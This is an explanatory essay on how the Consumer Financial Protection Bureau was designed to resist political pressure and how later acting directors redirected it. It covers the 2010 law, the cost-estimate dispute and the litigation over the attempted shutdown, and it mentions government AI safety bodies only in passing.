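# How the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was redirected by new political leaders, and what that implies for AI safety bodies

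## How the Bureau was created and what was meant to protect it

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the United States agency that regulates mortgages, credit cards, payday loans, debt collection and other financial products for households. Congress created it by law in 2010, after a financial crisis, and gave it unusual legal protection against political pressure. That law stayed in force, but an acting director appointed by President Trump turned the Bureau away from much of its earlier work in 2017 and 2018, and from February 2025 officials of the second Trump administration halted most of its activity and tried to dismiss most of its staff.

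Political scientists call an official or body with authority to direct an agency a principal. Most agencies have several, such as the president, Congress and the agency's own head, and they often want different things. Redirection happens when an agency's leaders change what it works on without a change in the law that created it. For example, the head of a restaurant inspectorate might tell inspectors to go out only after a complaint, even though the hygiene laws haven't changed. Insulation means the legal features meant to keep an agency out of day-to-day political control, such as separate funding or a limit on firing its head.

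The Bureau had a good deal of protection. Government AI safety bodies, which test advanced AI systems or study their risks, are mostly younger than the Bureau was in 2017 and have less legal protection.

### The crisis and Warren's proposal

In the early 2000s, American lenders sold large numbers of subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. Many started with a low interest rate that jumped after two or three years. Borrowers who could not afford the new payment had to refinance or sell, and both options depended on rising house prices. Prices peaked in 2006 and then fell. Defaults spread, causing losses for the banks and investors that had bought securities backed by the loans. In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and credit markets largely stopped functioning.

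*The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Banking Committee's report on its reform bill, treated this as a failure of consumer protection as much as of banking. One witness testified that rates on such loans could jump by 30 to 40 percent or more. The general counsel of Countrywide, one of the biggest subprime lenders, acknowledged that about 60 percent of the people who qualified for its hybrid adjustable-rate loans would not have qualified at the full rate. So the lender knew that most of these customers would need a new loan or a buyer within a few years.

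Seven federal agencies helped write or enforce consumer finance rules, and the committee thought having so many was part of the problem. The banking agencies' first job was to keep banks solvent, so they tended to view a bank's treatment of its customers as a legal or reputational risk to the bank. Lenders that were not banks got hardly any attention. The Federal Trade Commission, which was responsible for policing them, had about 70 staff for roughly 100,000 firms and no power to examine their books.

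Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had reached a similar diagnosis before the worst of the crisis. In her 2007 essay *Unsafe at Any Rate*, she pointed out that no shop in America could sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a lender could sell a family a mortgage with the same chance of putting them on the street. Toasters had a safety regulator, while the rules for loans depended on who was lending. By Warren's figures, 52 percent of subprime mortgages in 2005 came from companies with no federal supervision. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their charters, so a regulator that pressed a bank too hard risked losing it.

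Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modeled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission that Congress had set up in 1972. It would review mortgages, credit cards and car loans, collect data on which products people misunderstood, ban some terms and require clearer disclosure of others. Warren conceded that the industry might come to steer the commission, a process known as capture, but thought an agency with real powers was better than the available alternatives.

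### The 2010 law and its votes

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner released a reform plan in June 2009. The House passed its bill on December 11, 2009, and the Senate passed its own version on May 20, 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Regulatory Reform and the 111th Congress*. Title X of the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, created the Bureau.

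The votes split largely along party lines. No Republican voted for the House bill, which passed by 223 to 202 in December 2009. Four Republicans voted for the Senate's version, which passed by 59 to 39. The House passed the final text on June 30, 2010 by 237 to 192, and the Senate passed it on July 15 by 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favor in each chamber. Ending a filibuster, the delaying tactic a minority can use to keep a measure from coming to a vote, also required 60 senators, so losing one supporter in the Senate could have blocked the bill. President Obama signed it on July 21.

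### What the Bureau does

The Bureau opened on July 21, 2011, and took over consumer finance powers from the older agencies. Its work falls under five heads:

- Rules. Since January 2014 a Bureau rule has required mortgage lenders to check that a borrower can afford the loan at its full rate, and not merely at the low starting rate.
- Supervision, the regular examination of financial firms, most of it confidential. Examiners might pull a sample of accounts at a company that collects mortgage payments and check whether it credited each payment on the day it arrived.
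- Enforcement: investigations, lawsuits and orders against firms that broke the law. In September 2016 the Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million because the bank's employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for.
- Complaints. Someone who finds a stranger's debt on their credit report can file a complaint on the Bureau's website, and the Bureau sends it to the company for an answer.
- Research. In 2022 the Bureau's researchers estimated that Americans' credit records carried $88 billion of medical debt.

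By December 2024 this work had returned more than $21 billion to consumers. *Trump Has Sidelined the CFPB. Warren is Fighting Back* (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026) takes this figure from the Bureau's website. The Bureau's defenders often quote it, but it leaves out firms' compliance costs, which critics would raise first.

### A single director who was hard to fire

Warren had proposed a commission, but Congress chose a single director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Under the law as first enacted, set out in the U.S. Code chapter *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2011), the director serves five years and may stay on until a successor takes office. The president could remove the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a kind of restriction called for-cause protection. The Supreme Court struck down the Bureau's for-cause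 protection in 2020.

Part of the reasoning comes from the committee's complaint that seven agencies had shared responsibility under the old system, so nobody had to answer for the failure. Putting one agency in charge dealt with that, and putting one person in charge of the agency extended the same idea. The drafters also had a model in the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks and runs an agency alone for a five-year term. The committee based the Bureau's autonomy provisions partly on the statute for that office.

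The director's five-year term was longer than a president's four-year term, so a director who took office partway through one presidency could expect to serve into the next. This protection depended on the removal rule, because without it a new president could have dismissed the director on taking office.

The Bureau is part of the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, but the same chapter bars the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors from intervening in the Bureau's cases, hiring or firing its staff, or delaying its rules. It also lets Bureau officials testify to Congress without first clearing their testimony with the White House.

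### Money from the Federal Reserve

Most federal agencies are funded by appropriations, the sums that Congress votes each year, but the Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve System. The Bureau's director decides what amount is "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Board of Governors must transfer that amount from the System's "combined earnings," up to a yearly limit called the transfer cap. The cap started at 10 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses for 2009 and reached 12 percent, or about $598 million, in fiscal year 2013, with yearly adjustments after that for growth in public-sector pay. The appropriations committees may not review the money. The director must send the Bureau's financial plans to the White House budget office but does not need that office's approval. Congress lowered the cap in 2025, and the meaning of "combined earnings" has since been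 disputed.

The Senate Banking Committee explained this choice more fully than any of the others. It called funding outside the appropriations process "absolutely essential" to a financial regulator's independence. It had in mind the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That office had to ask Congress for its budget every year, and the committee believed that the repeated pressure this invited had helped make the office ineffective. Congress replaced it in 2008 and exempted its successor from appropriations.

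Because of this precedent, the drafters feared that a regulated industry would influence its regulator through the legislators who control the regulator's budget. They took less care to guard against a director who wants little or no money. The law caps the transfer and leaves the amount below the cap to the director's judgment.

### Duties and named offices

The third protection is a list of statutory duties, which the agency "shall" rather than "may" perform. The director must set up units for research, community affairs and complaints, and the complaints unit must have a toll-free number, a website and a database. The director must also report to Congress on complaints by March 31 each year and appear before committees of both houses twice a year. The Bureau must have an ombudsman and a Consumer Advisory Board that meets at least twice a year. The law also names four offices: Fair Lending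 and Equal Opportunity, Financial Education, Service Member Affairs, and Financial Protection for Older Americans. In February 2025, as the fight over the Bureau's staff began, the advocacy group Protect Borrowers compiled a catalog of such duties, *CFPB Statutory Requirements*.

The committee wanted the research and complaints units so that the Bureau would know its markets, and it considered monitoring those markets essential. It justified the fair lending office with evidence of discriminatory pricing in car loans and some mortgages. It required that advisory board members be appointed without regard to party, citing a 2004 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that an advisory committee loses value once people see it as political.

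Individual members of Congress also had their own projects. The committee's bill had named only two offices, fair lending and financial literacy, and the list grew before the final vote. On the day of that vote, Senator Daniel Akaka of Hawaii praised the financial education office and thanked Dodd for working with him on the bill (Congressional Record, 2010). An office named in the statute is harder to abolish than one that exists only on an organization chart, because abolishing it takes another act of Congress.

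Keeping such an office small is much easier, because the director "may fix the number of, and appoint and direct, all employees", and the fair lending office has whatever powers the director delegates to it. The law mostly protects the director from outside control by appropriators, the central bank, the White House budget office and, in the original design, a president who wanted a different director. It leaves the director very free to run the Bureau as they choose.

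### The checks Congress added

Congress placed several checks on the Bureau. A council of financial regulators can set aside a Bureau rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule would endanger the banking system. The Senate committee included this power to reassure critics, although it noted that no evidence at its hearings had shown consumer rules to be a threat to banks. The House and administration versions gave the agency full authority over its rules, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Comparison Consumer Financial Protection Agency Bills*. The Bureau must also weigh the costs and benefits of each rule and consult the bank regulators before proposing one. The Government Accountability Office audits its accounts every year.

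### The refusal to confirm a director

Republicans in Congress renewed the dispute over the Bureau's structure before it opened. CNNMoney's *Republicans* (2011) reports that 44 of the 47 Republican senators wrote to Obama on May 5, 2011. They would not confirm a director from either party until Congress changed the agency. American Banker's *Senate GOP Vows Not to Confirm Any CFPB Nominee Without Agency Changes* lists their terms: a five-member commission in place of the director, funding through appropriations, and a power for bank regulators to override the Bureau. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, called the Bureau one of the "least accountable and most powerful agencies in Washington" in a statement quoted in Government Executive's *GOP senators vow to block consumer bureau nominee* (2011).

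The first two demands targeted the provisions that insulated the Bureau. The senators objected to a lack of democratic control, which was in a sense the same independence that the drafters had intended as protection.

Democrats answered that the checks already existed. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement of Banking Committee Chairman Tim Johnson in Response to Republicans' Threat* (2011), Johnson maintained that no other financial regulator faced so many. He had a fair point about rules, which the council could veto, but the veto did not address the Republicans' main complaint, which was about the budget and how much one person could decide alone. Another early defense of the design, *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection* (2011), drew on legal scholar Rachel Barkow's work on how an agency's structure can help it avoid capture.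 The House Financial Services Committee's *Responsible Consumer Financial Protection Regulations Act of 2011* recommended a bill, which never became law, to replace the director with a five-person commission.

The senators were a minority and could not repeal Title X, but they could keep part of it from taking effect by blocking the confirmation of a director. Until a director took office, the Treasury secretary could exercise the powers that the Bureau had inherited from older agencies. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve believed that the Bureau's new powers over nonbank lenders had to wait for a director.

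Obama had chosen Warren to set up the Bureau, but strategists in both parties doubted that she could get 60 votes even before the letter, according to CU Times in *Senate GOP Threatens Filibuster on Consumer Bureau* (2011). In July 2011 he instead nominated Richard Cordray, a former Ohio attorney general who was running the Bureau's enforcement team. Senate Republicans blocked the nomination in December. On January 4, 2012, Obama installed Cordray by recess appointment, which the Constitution allows a president to use to fill a post without a Senate vote while the Senate is away. Republicans denied that the Senate was away, since it had been holding sessions of a few minutes every three days.

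The maneuver gave the Bureau a director whose appointment was open to challenge. In January 2013 a federal appeals court held that Obama's appointments to the National Labor Relations Board, made on the same day and in the same way as Cordray's, were unconstitutional. McConnell said the ruling applied equally to Cordray. A week later 43 Republican senators repeated their 2011 demands in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Mitch McConnell as *McConnell, 42 Senators Demand Accountability and Transparency at the Consumer Financial Protection* (2013). They described the Bureau as "insulated from congressional oversight of its actions and its budget". Legal Newsline's *GOP senators tell Obama they will fight confirmation of any CFPB director* described the dispute as "not necessarily because of Cordray himself" but about how much power any one person should hold.

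Orrick's *Senate Democrats Complete Battle Lines over CFPB Nomination* (2013) records that 54 of the 55 senators in the Democratic caucus backed both Cordray and the existing structure, and objected that no party had ever blocked a nominee in order to redesign the agency. In July 2013, after Democratic leaders threatened to abolish the filibuster for executive nominees, the Senate confirmed Cordray by 66 to 34 without any of the changes the Republicans had asked for.

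### The Bureau's heads since 2012

Republican senators dropped their vow to refuse any director after the presidency changed hands. In December 2018 they confirmed Kathy Kraninger, a Trump nominee, by 50 to 49, even though the Bureau still had a single director and still got its money from the Federal Reserve. The Senate has confirmed only three of the Bureau's nine heads since 2012 as director. The other six were acting directors, who serve temporarily without that confirmation.

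The latest change in leadership came on August 1, 2026, when Russell Vought's term ran out and Mark Paoletta, the Bureau's chief legal officer, became acting director, as Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*. The CFPB's *Mark Paoletta, Acting Director* page gives the same date. By September 17, a Senate committee had voted along party lines to send the nomination of a permanent director, Brian Johnson, to the full Senate, as Williams (2026) reported in *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*. The nomination appears to have been still pending in early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged senators to back him in its letter *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

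- Richard Cordray, director, January 4, 2012 to November 24, 2017 (Obama; recess appointment, then confirmed in July 2013).
- Mick Mulvaney, acting director, November 25, 2017 to December 11, 2018 (Trump; also White House budget director). Leandra English, Cordray's deputy, claimed the post as well.
- Kathy Kraninger, director, December 11, 2018 to January 20, 2021 (Trump).
- Dave Uejio, acting director, January 20 to October 12, 2021 (Biden).
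- Rohit Chopra, director, October 12, 2021 to February 1, 2025 (Biden; fired by Trump).
- Zixta Martinez, acting director, February 1 to 3, 2025 (Chopra's deputy, who stepped up by operation of law).
- Scott Bessent, acting director, February 3 to 7, 2025 (Trump; also Treasury secretary).
- Russell Vought, acting director, February 7, 2025 to August 1, 2026 (Trump; also White House budget director).
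- Mark Paoletta, acting director since August 1, 2026 (Trump).

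## Two views of whether the Bureau was rightly redirected

The two sides disagree about whether the Bureau's earlier work helped or hurt households. They also disagree about how far a president's appointee may go in undoing that work while the 2010 law remains in force.

### The case for redirecting it

Mick Mulvaney gave the best-known defense of redirection in an email to the whole staff on January 23, 2018, two months after becoming acting director (Mulvaney 2018, *To Everybody from the Acting Director*). He began by denying that he meant to close the Bureau, since "the law doesn't allow that", but he objected to its attitude. Under Richard Cordray, he wrote, the staff had seen themselves as the "good guys" and had set out to "push the envelope", meaning to test the limits of the law.

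Mulvaney thought this was wrong for any government office, since such an office works for everyone, including credit card companies. He asked the staff to think about what an investigation does to a firm that has broken no law. If the Bureau loses in court, its lawyers move on to the next case, but the firm can't get back its money or its good name. If a years-long investigation forces the firm to close, its workers also lose their jobs.

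He promised to pursue measurable harm that consumers could not have avoided, to write formal rules before punishing anyone for breaking them, and to quantify costs and benefits. He also wanted complaints to guide the Bureau's priorities. Almost a third of the complaints in 2016 concerned debt collection, and only 2 percent concerned payday loans. But complaint counts are a weak guide to harm, because a small market produces few complaints however badly its firms treat customers.

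His best argument was that the Bureau should stay within its legal limits. If Congress wanted it to do more than the 2010 law provided, Congress could change the law. He warned that an agency that stretches its powers for a good cause leaves those broader powers to successors with a different cause. Opponents of the 2025 cuts could use that passage against Russell Vought almost unchanged.

Mulvaney attributed the "pushing the envelope" line to Cordray, but American Banker's *CFPB's Mulvaney blasts prior leadership, charts new mission for bureau* pointed out that it came from an unnamed former official, so it is one person's description of how the Bureau worked under Cordray. In *The CFPB and the Rule of Law*, the law firm Davis Polk nevertheless found "a deep commitment to the rule of law" in the email. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected in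 *Instead of "Pushing the Envelope," CFPB Acting Director Mulvaney is Mailing It* (2018) that Mulvaney had left out the abuses that led Congress to create the Bureau. Elizabeth Warren, by then a senator, noted that the email came on the same day as news that the Bureau had dropped an investigation into a lender that had donated to Mulvaney's campaigns.

Vought (2026) went further in *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*, telling the Senate Banking Committee on July 16, 2026, two weeks before he left the post, that the Bureau he took over had been "weaponized" and "out-of-control" and had greatly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. He said it had pursued a political agenda without oversight from elected officials. The White House office that reviews other agencies' draft rules now reviews the Bureau's as well, and Bureau examiners begin each examination by reading a "Humility Pledge".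 His argument is about democratic control, since voters can't remove Bureau officials themselves but can remove the president who gives them orders.

At the hearings, Vought defended his decision to drop cases brought under earlier directors. In remarks quoted by Banking Dive, he said the cases relied on "novel legal theories" that the statute did not support, and that the Bureau could leave a matter to the state if a state regulator was already acting on it. According to the ABA Banking Journal, Vought and Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, also argued that limits on credit card rates and overdraft fees hurt the people they are supposed to protect, because lenders respond by offering less credit and some customers turn to unregulated lenders.

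### The estimate of what the Bureau cost

Vought told the senators that the Bureau had cost consumers $237 billion to $369 billion since 2011. His figure comes from *Estimating the Cost of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to Consumers* (2026), a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. Nearly all of it, $222 billion to $350 billion, is extra interest that the Council believes borrowers paid through 2024.

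1. They looked for a jump in price. The Bureau's 2013 mortgage rule gave lenders a safe harbor, meaning protection from certain lawsuits, on loans to people whose debt payments came to no more than 43 percent of their income. Above that line, lenders had to document more and faced a greater legal risk. The economists compared loans just above the line with loans just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Interest rates just above the line were about 16 basis points (0.16 of a percentage point) higher. On a $400,000 loan that is about $640 a year.
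2. They applied the jump to all mortgages. By their calculation, 16 basis points meant 4.3 percent more interest. They took 4.3 percent as the upper estimate of what the Bureau adds to the interest on any mortgage and 2.73 percent as the lower one. They then multiplied by the average interest rate, the value of all mortgages made from 2011 through 2024 and the average time that a borrowed dollar stays unpaid. This gave $116 billion to $183 billion.
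3. They extended the result to car loans and credit cards. They had no similar jump to measure there, so they used complaints to the Bureau as a gauge of how heavily it regulates each market. Mortgages drew one complaint for every $85.3 million lent, car loans one for every $87.2 million and credit cards one for every $15.9 million. Scaling the mortgage markup in this way gave $32 billion to $51 billion for car loans and $74 billion to $116 billion for cards.

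The Council then added between $1.5 billion and $5.7 billion for the loss from loans that lenders never made, and about $13 billion for the Bureau's budget and the economic cost of the taxes needed to replace that money. It left out $21 billion in paperwork costs because lenders had probably already passed some of those on to borrowers.

The first step is the soundest. Academic economists cited by the Council had already found a jump of 10 to 15 basis points at the same line. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, objected in Credit Slips' *The Council of Economic Advisers Discredits Itself* (2026) that people with more debt are riskier and would pay more anyway. This matters less close to the line, since a borrower at 44 percent is barely riskier than one at 42. But the Council also found about 38 percent fewer loans just above the line, so lenders may have chosen those borrowers differently.

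The second step is much weaker. The 16 basis points come from jumbo loans, which are too large for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Until October 2022, loans the two companies could buy had another route to the safe harbor, even when the borrower's debts were above 43 percent of income. Industry lawyers who welcomed the Council's attention to the Bureau's costs raised this point in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump Administration says CFPB has cost consumers hundreds of billions of dollars* (2026), and wrote that lenders had relied much more on that other route.

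The Council's appendix supports them. For loans below jumbo size, the jump at 43 percent was only about 2.5 basis points. Applying that smaller jump to every mortgage would cut the upper mortgage estimate from $183 billion to about $29 billion, and would also lower the estimates for car loans and credit cards. The Council also applied the full markup to loans below 43 percent, which it had used as the cheaper comparison group, and to loans made before the rule took effect in January 2014. The Council responds that the jump captures only part of the cost, because no loan was wholly free of the Bureau's scrutiny. That may be so, but the study doesn't measure the rest.

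Levitin also blamed part of the effect on the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which in 2014 told the companies to stop buying most loans without the safe harbor. That order could have made such loans more expensive no matter who ran the Bureau. But it can't explain the jump for jumbo loans, which the companies couldn't buy anyway.

His criticism of the third step is harder to answer. A complaint may be a sign of too little regulation as easily as too much. Mortgages are far more heavily regulated than car loans, yet the two draw complaints at almost the same rate. The Council also doesn't explain a change in its arithmetic. It reports that car loans drew complaints at 98 percent of the mortgage rate and cards at 5.4 times that rate, but then multiplies by 0.7 and 5.1. The change makes the total smaller, so it is not a sign that the Council inflated the result.

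The Council counted no benefits beyond the Bureau's own $21 billion figure. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America suggested several in American Banker's *White House report says CFPB raised borrowing costs*. For example, overdraft fees fell from $12 billion in 2019 to under $6 billion in 2023, and foreclosure filings fell by 87 percent after the new mortgage rules. The Bureau wasn't responsible for all of that, since the economy was also recovering from the crisis. Levitin also pointed out that Congress, not the Bureau, required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay, and that the Bureau's safe harbor made the requirement easier to meet. Some of the cost therefore comes from the statute, which a new director cannot repeal.

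The Bureau very likely made some loans more expensive. The Council's study is not a good guide to how much.

### The $21 billion returned to consumers

The Bureau's defenders respond that it had secured more than $21 billion in relief for consumers by the end of 2024. That total comes from its enforcement and supervision work and includes refunds, compensation, reductions in what people owed, and canceled debts, but not fines. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that opposes the 2025 cuts, somewhat loosely describes the whole sum as restitution in its summary of *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*. A canceled debt is worth less than its face value to someone who could never have paid it.

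The lawyers at Consumer Finance Monitor also object that companies often settle because fighting would cost more, so a payment does not prove that anyone was harmed. They are right about individual cases, although it would take a great many groundless settlements to account for $21 billion. The figure also leaves out money that firms never took from customers because a rule or the prospect of an examination deterred them. The Council compares this $21 billion, which comes only from the Bureau's cases, with its own estimate of the cost of everything the Bureau does.

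Senate Democrats' staff estimated in July 2026 that the redirection had cost Americans up to $26.5 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Vought Hearing, New Banking Committee Report* (2026). About $19 billion of that fell in 2025 and $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026. The ABA Banking Journal noted that the report was two and a half pages long, which leaves little room to justify such a large estimate. A week later, Warren cited a figure of "over $26 billion".

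### The case against ending it

Warren's own argument is partly about motive. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Delivers Remarks At Hearing Of Trump CFPB Nominee Brian Johnson* (2026), she said Vought and Trump had spent 18 months trying to kill the Bureau and that, when they failed, Vought made it work for companies willing to pay Trump and his allies. In the committee's *Warren Presses Vought on CFPB Cancelling Consumer Relief from Huge Companies* (2026), she counted more than 40 dropped enforcement actions. One was a $2 billion case against Capital One, where the nominee, Brian Johnson, had worked since 2024. The timing doesn't prove a payoff, and Vought had his own explanation for dropping cases. But if Warren is right about the motive, the decisions were improper even if a director has the right to drop cases.

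The legal argument doesn't depend on corruption. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the Bureau's employees, sued in February 2025, together with consumer groups and others. Its *En Banc Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026) argues that the "Executive Branch may not unilaterally abolish an agency created by Congress". It relies on the trial judge's finding that officials had been carrying out a "concerted, expedited effort to shut the agency down entirely". The suit challenged only the decision to close the Bureau, not Vought's power to choose which firms to examine and how to enforce the law. By the union's account, the government never argued that closing the Bureau would be legal. Its lawyers first denied that this was happening and later argued that the courts had no power to stop it.

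Current and former members of Congress, nearly all of them Democrats, wrote in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *En Banc Brief of Current and Former Members of Congress* (2026) that "[w]hen Congress creates an agency, that agency is required by law to exist." They cited President Reagan, who wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and sent Congress a bill to do it. Congress did not pass the bill, and the commission kept working until a law ended it in 1995. They also cited temporary laws that Congress passed between 1932 and 1984 to let presidents reorganize the government. The 1932 version allowed President Hoover to merge agencies but not to abolish them. Hoover complained about the limit and asked for more power, which he would not have needed to do if presidents already had it.

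The members also rely on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. The members quote Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion: "The Executive, except for recommendation and veto, has no legislative power." They argue that abolishing an agency means undoing a law, so a president who does it alone is legislating.

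The Constitutional Accountability Center had pressed the comparison with Truman in an earlier brief, because a later Supreme Court case favored the government. That case, *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), held that an official who exceeds a power granted by statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The Center answered that *Dalton* itself distinguishes "a want of power" from the misuse of a power Congress has given. It argued that Vought had no power to abolish the Bureau, just as Truman had no power to seize steel mills.

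The comparison with *Youngstown* is weakest on statutory authority. Truman could not point to a law that authorized the seizure, while Vought can point to several provisions of the 2010 act, which lets the director decide how many people to employ and what they do. A director may cancel a contract, dismiss a worker or drop an examination, and each step looks like ordinary management. The opponents have to show that the steps together amounted to something no director may do. Their case therefore depends heavily on the judge's finding that there was a plan to close the Bureau, without which *Youngstown* would be a distant precedent.

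### What both sides accept

Both sides accept that a new head may set new priorities. The members of Congress list "determining policy priorities" and "managing federal employees" among what a president can do without a new law. On that reasoning, most of what Mulvaney did in 2018 was within his power, though Warren disliked it.

They also agree, at least formally, that only Congress may abolish the Bureau. Mulvaney said so in his email. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Vought tells Congress CFPB needs major changes, even abolishment* (2026) reports that Vought told the Senate he would prefer the Bureau abolished, but maintained in the same testimony that he had continued to run it in line with its legal purpose. He also asked Congress to put the Bureau's funding under yearly appropriations, which is consistent with accepting that the decision belongs to Congress.

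But nine months earlier, in October 2025, Vought told the press that he wanted to "close down the agency" and expected to succeed within two or three months, according to the National Treasury Employees Union. Trump had said publicly in February 2025 that his administration had already shut it down. Officials accepted the common ground more firmly in court filings and prepared testimony than in their other statements.

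### Where they part

One disagreement is about when cutting the Bureau amounts to abolishing it. Vought said he had tried to "downscale this agency to the maximum extent possible" while still serving its purpose, a standard that leaves the size of the staff to the director. The members of Congress argue that shrinking the Bureau until it can't perform its statutory duties is as unlawful as closing it. They say Vought had passed that point, but not where it lies. In the union's view, a plan to close the Bureau would itself be illegal, even while most of the staff still worked there.

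Suppose the Bureau had 200 employees to answer the complaint line, file the reports to Congress and staff each office named in the law with one or two people. On Vought's approach, that could still be a working Bureau. The members of Congress would ask whether 200 people can examine the country's largest banks, and the union would ask why the director had settled on 200. The tests matter more as the proposed cuts get smaller, because smaller cuts are harder to call an abolition. In April 2025 the administration tried to remove 90 percent of the workforce. By June 2026, when a federal appeals court blocked its latest plan, it was proposing to remove about two-thirds, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

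They also disagree about whether courts may decide the dispute. The government called the lawsuit a "broad programmatic attack" on how the Bureau carries out its duties. Two of the three judges who first heard the appeal ruled in August 2025 that the employees had to use the separate complaints system for federal workers and that the court could not hear the other plaintiffs' claims. The full court later agreed to rehear the case. The worry behind the government's position is sensible, because judges have no special knowledge of how many bank examiners the country needs, and if any large cut can lead to a trial, courts will supervise a lot of agencies.

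The union replied that the government did not dispute that a court could review a shutdown order published in the official gazette. It argued that officials should not escape review by leaving the order unwritten. Leaving the matter to Congress is also a problem because Congress has already passed the law that requires the Bureau to exist. To enforce that law against an unwilling president, Congress might have to pass another one over a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. A president with the support of just over a third of one chamber could then keep an agency closed even though a majority had created it.

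The oldest disagreement is about whether the Bureau should have been insulated from elections. In 2010, one party's majority designed an agency that later election winners would find hard to steer. From 2011 onward, Senate Republicans objected to its single director and separate funding, and Vought's complaint about "independent" agencies is a broader version of theirs. Vought told the Senate that the Supreme Court had since confirmed in *Slaughter* that no such agencies exist.

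Defenders of the design reply that Congress is elected too. Both houses voted for the insulation, an elected president signed it, and a later majority can repeal it. Republicans held the presidency and both houses in 2017–2018 and again from 2025, and they left the Bureau in place, although Senate Democrats could use the filibuster to block repeal. Defenders can also point out that the drafters feared that industry would use the budget to put pressure on the Bureau.

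The democratic argument is strong on who should give the director orders. It is much weaker on whether those orders may include closing the Bureau, because elected officials also passed the statute. Someone could agree with Vought about *Slaughter* and still think the shutdown is illegal.

Under Vought's remedy, White House review strengthens the president, while yearly appropriations would strengthen Congress, which might use them to protect the Bureau as well as to underfund it. Supporters of redirection also do not want every future election to reopen the question of the Bureau's direction. French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, warned that a later director could undo Vought's changes "with the stroke of a pen" unless Congress acted, according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026).

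## Three explanations of why the Bureau was easy to redirect

Scholars have three main explanations for why a new head can change the Bureau's direction so easily. The design explanation is that Congress gave nearly all of the Bureau's power to one post, so whoever holds the post gets that power. The support explanation is that the many people the Bureau helps each gain only a little and are not organized to defend it, while the firms it regulates are few and organized. The age explanation is that the Bureau was too young to have the routines, reputation and long-serving staff that slow down new leaders elsewhere.

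More than one of these explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, a commission would do little to help an agency whose main problem is a lack of political allies.

### Power that comes with the post

A new director or acting director controls the Bureau's budget request, staff and cases from the first day, and inherits the protection from outsiders that the drafters had intended for someone else. Because the Bureau has a single director, a new head doesn't have to persuade colleagues appointed by an earlier administration. Members of Congress who preferred the old course can't use a yearly appropriations bill to insist on it.

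In October 2017 Cordray asked the Federal Reserve for $217 million to run the Bureau for a quarter, and three months later Mulvaney asked for nothing. A January 2018 op-ed, *The Zero That Makes Mulvaney a Hero*, argued that Democrats had given the director vast power and that Mulvaney could "use it to shrink the bureau". Knight, a critic of Cordray at the libertarian Cato Institute, had similarly written when Mulvaney arrived that he would "wield the same power, but to forward a very different vision".

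*Commissioning the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Cuaresma, 2019) gives the fullest version of the design explanation. Cuaresma supports the Bureau and drew on her three years as a lawyer there. In her account, the design worked well for six years, and the Bureau carried on as before when Republicans won the House in 2010, the Senate in 2014 and the presidency in 2016. Its insulation from politics proved "illusory" when Cordray left. The best evidence for this explanation is that the Bureau changed course when its head changed, almost three years after Republicans took control of both houses of Congress.

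Cuaresma also thinks the design made the Bureau more political. One appointment decides who controls it, so each party has good reason to fight over that appointment. The R Street Institute's *Reining in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) likewise blames the Bureau's structure for "policy volatility" that hurts consumers. Brown and Silberman (2026) wrote in *The CFPB* that large swings in how the Bureau pursued its mission had undermined its credibility. Silberman had been the Bureau's acting deputy director, so the criticism doesn't come only from opponents.

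Cuaresma and Knight both wanted a commission, which a new president would take longer to control. Suppose five commissioners serve five-year terms, one term ends each year, and the president can't fire anyone early. A new president who inherits five opponents must wait for the third vacancy to get a majority. The wait is often shorter in practice, since a bipartisan commission may split three to two, so one vacancy can be enough. In a Supreme Court brief from the law firm Gupta Wessler (2020), scholars of financial regulation argued that "[n]o single feature of an agency's design determines agency accountability".

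### Why the drafters took the risk

The drafters must have known that a Republican president would one day choose the director. They also had an alternative in the House bill, which set up a commission because Barney Frank, who led the effort there, lacked the votes for the single director he preferred. When the Senate passed a bill with a single director, Frank agreed to it at once, according to Sitaraman (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Removal Power*.

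The political scientist Terry Moe offered a general theory of such choices in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on the chapter, quotes its main claim: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Moe thought interest groups fight as hard over an agency's structure as over its policies, and that two pressures distort the result. The notes on his 1990 companion chapter call these pressures political uncertainty and compromise.

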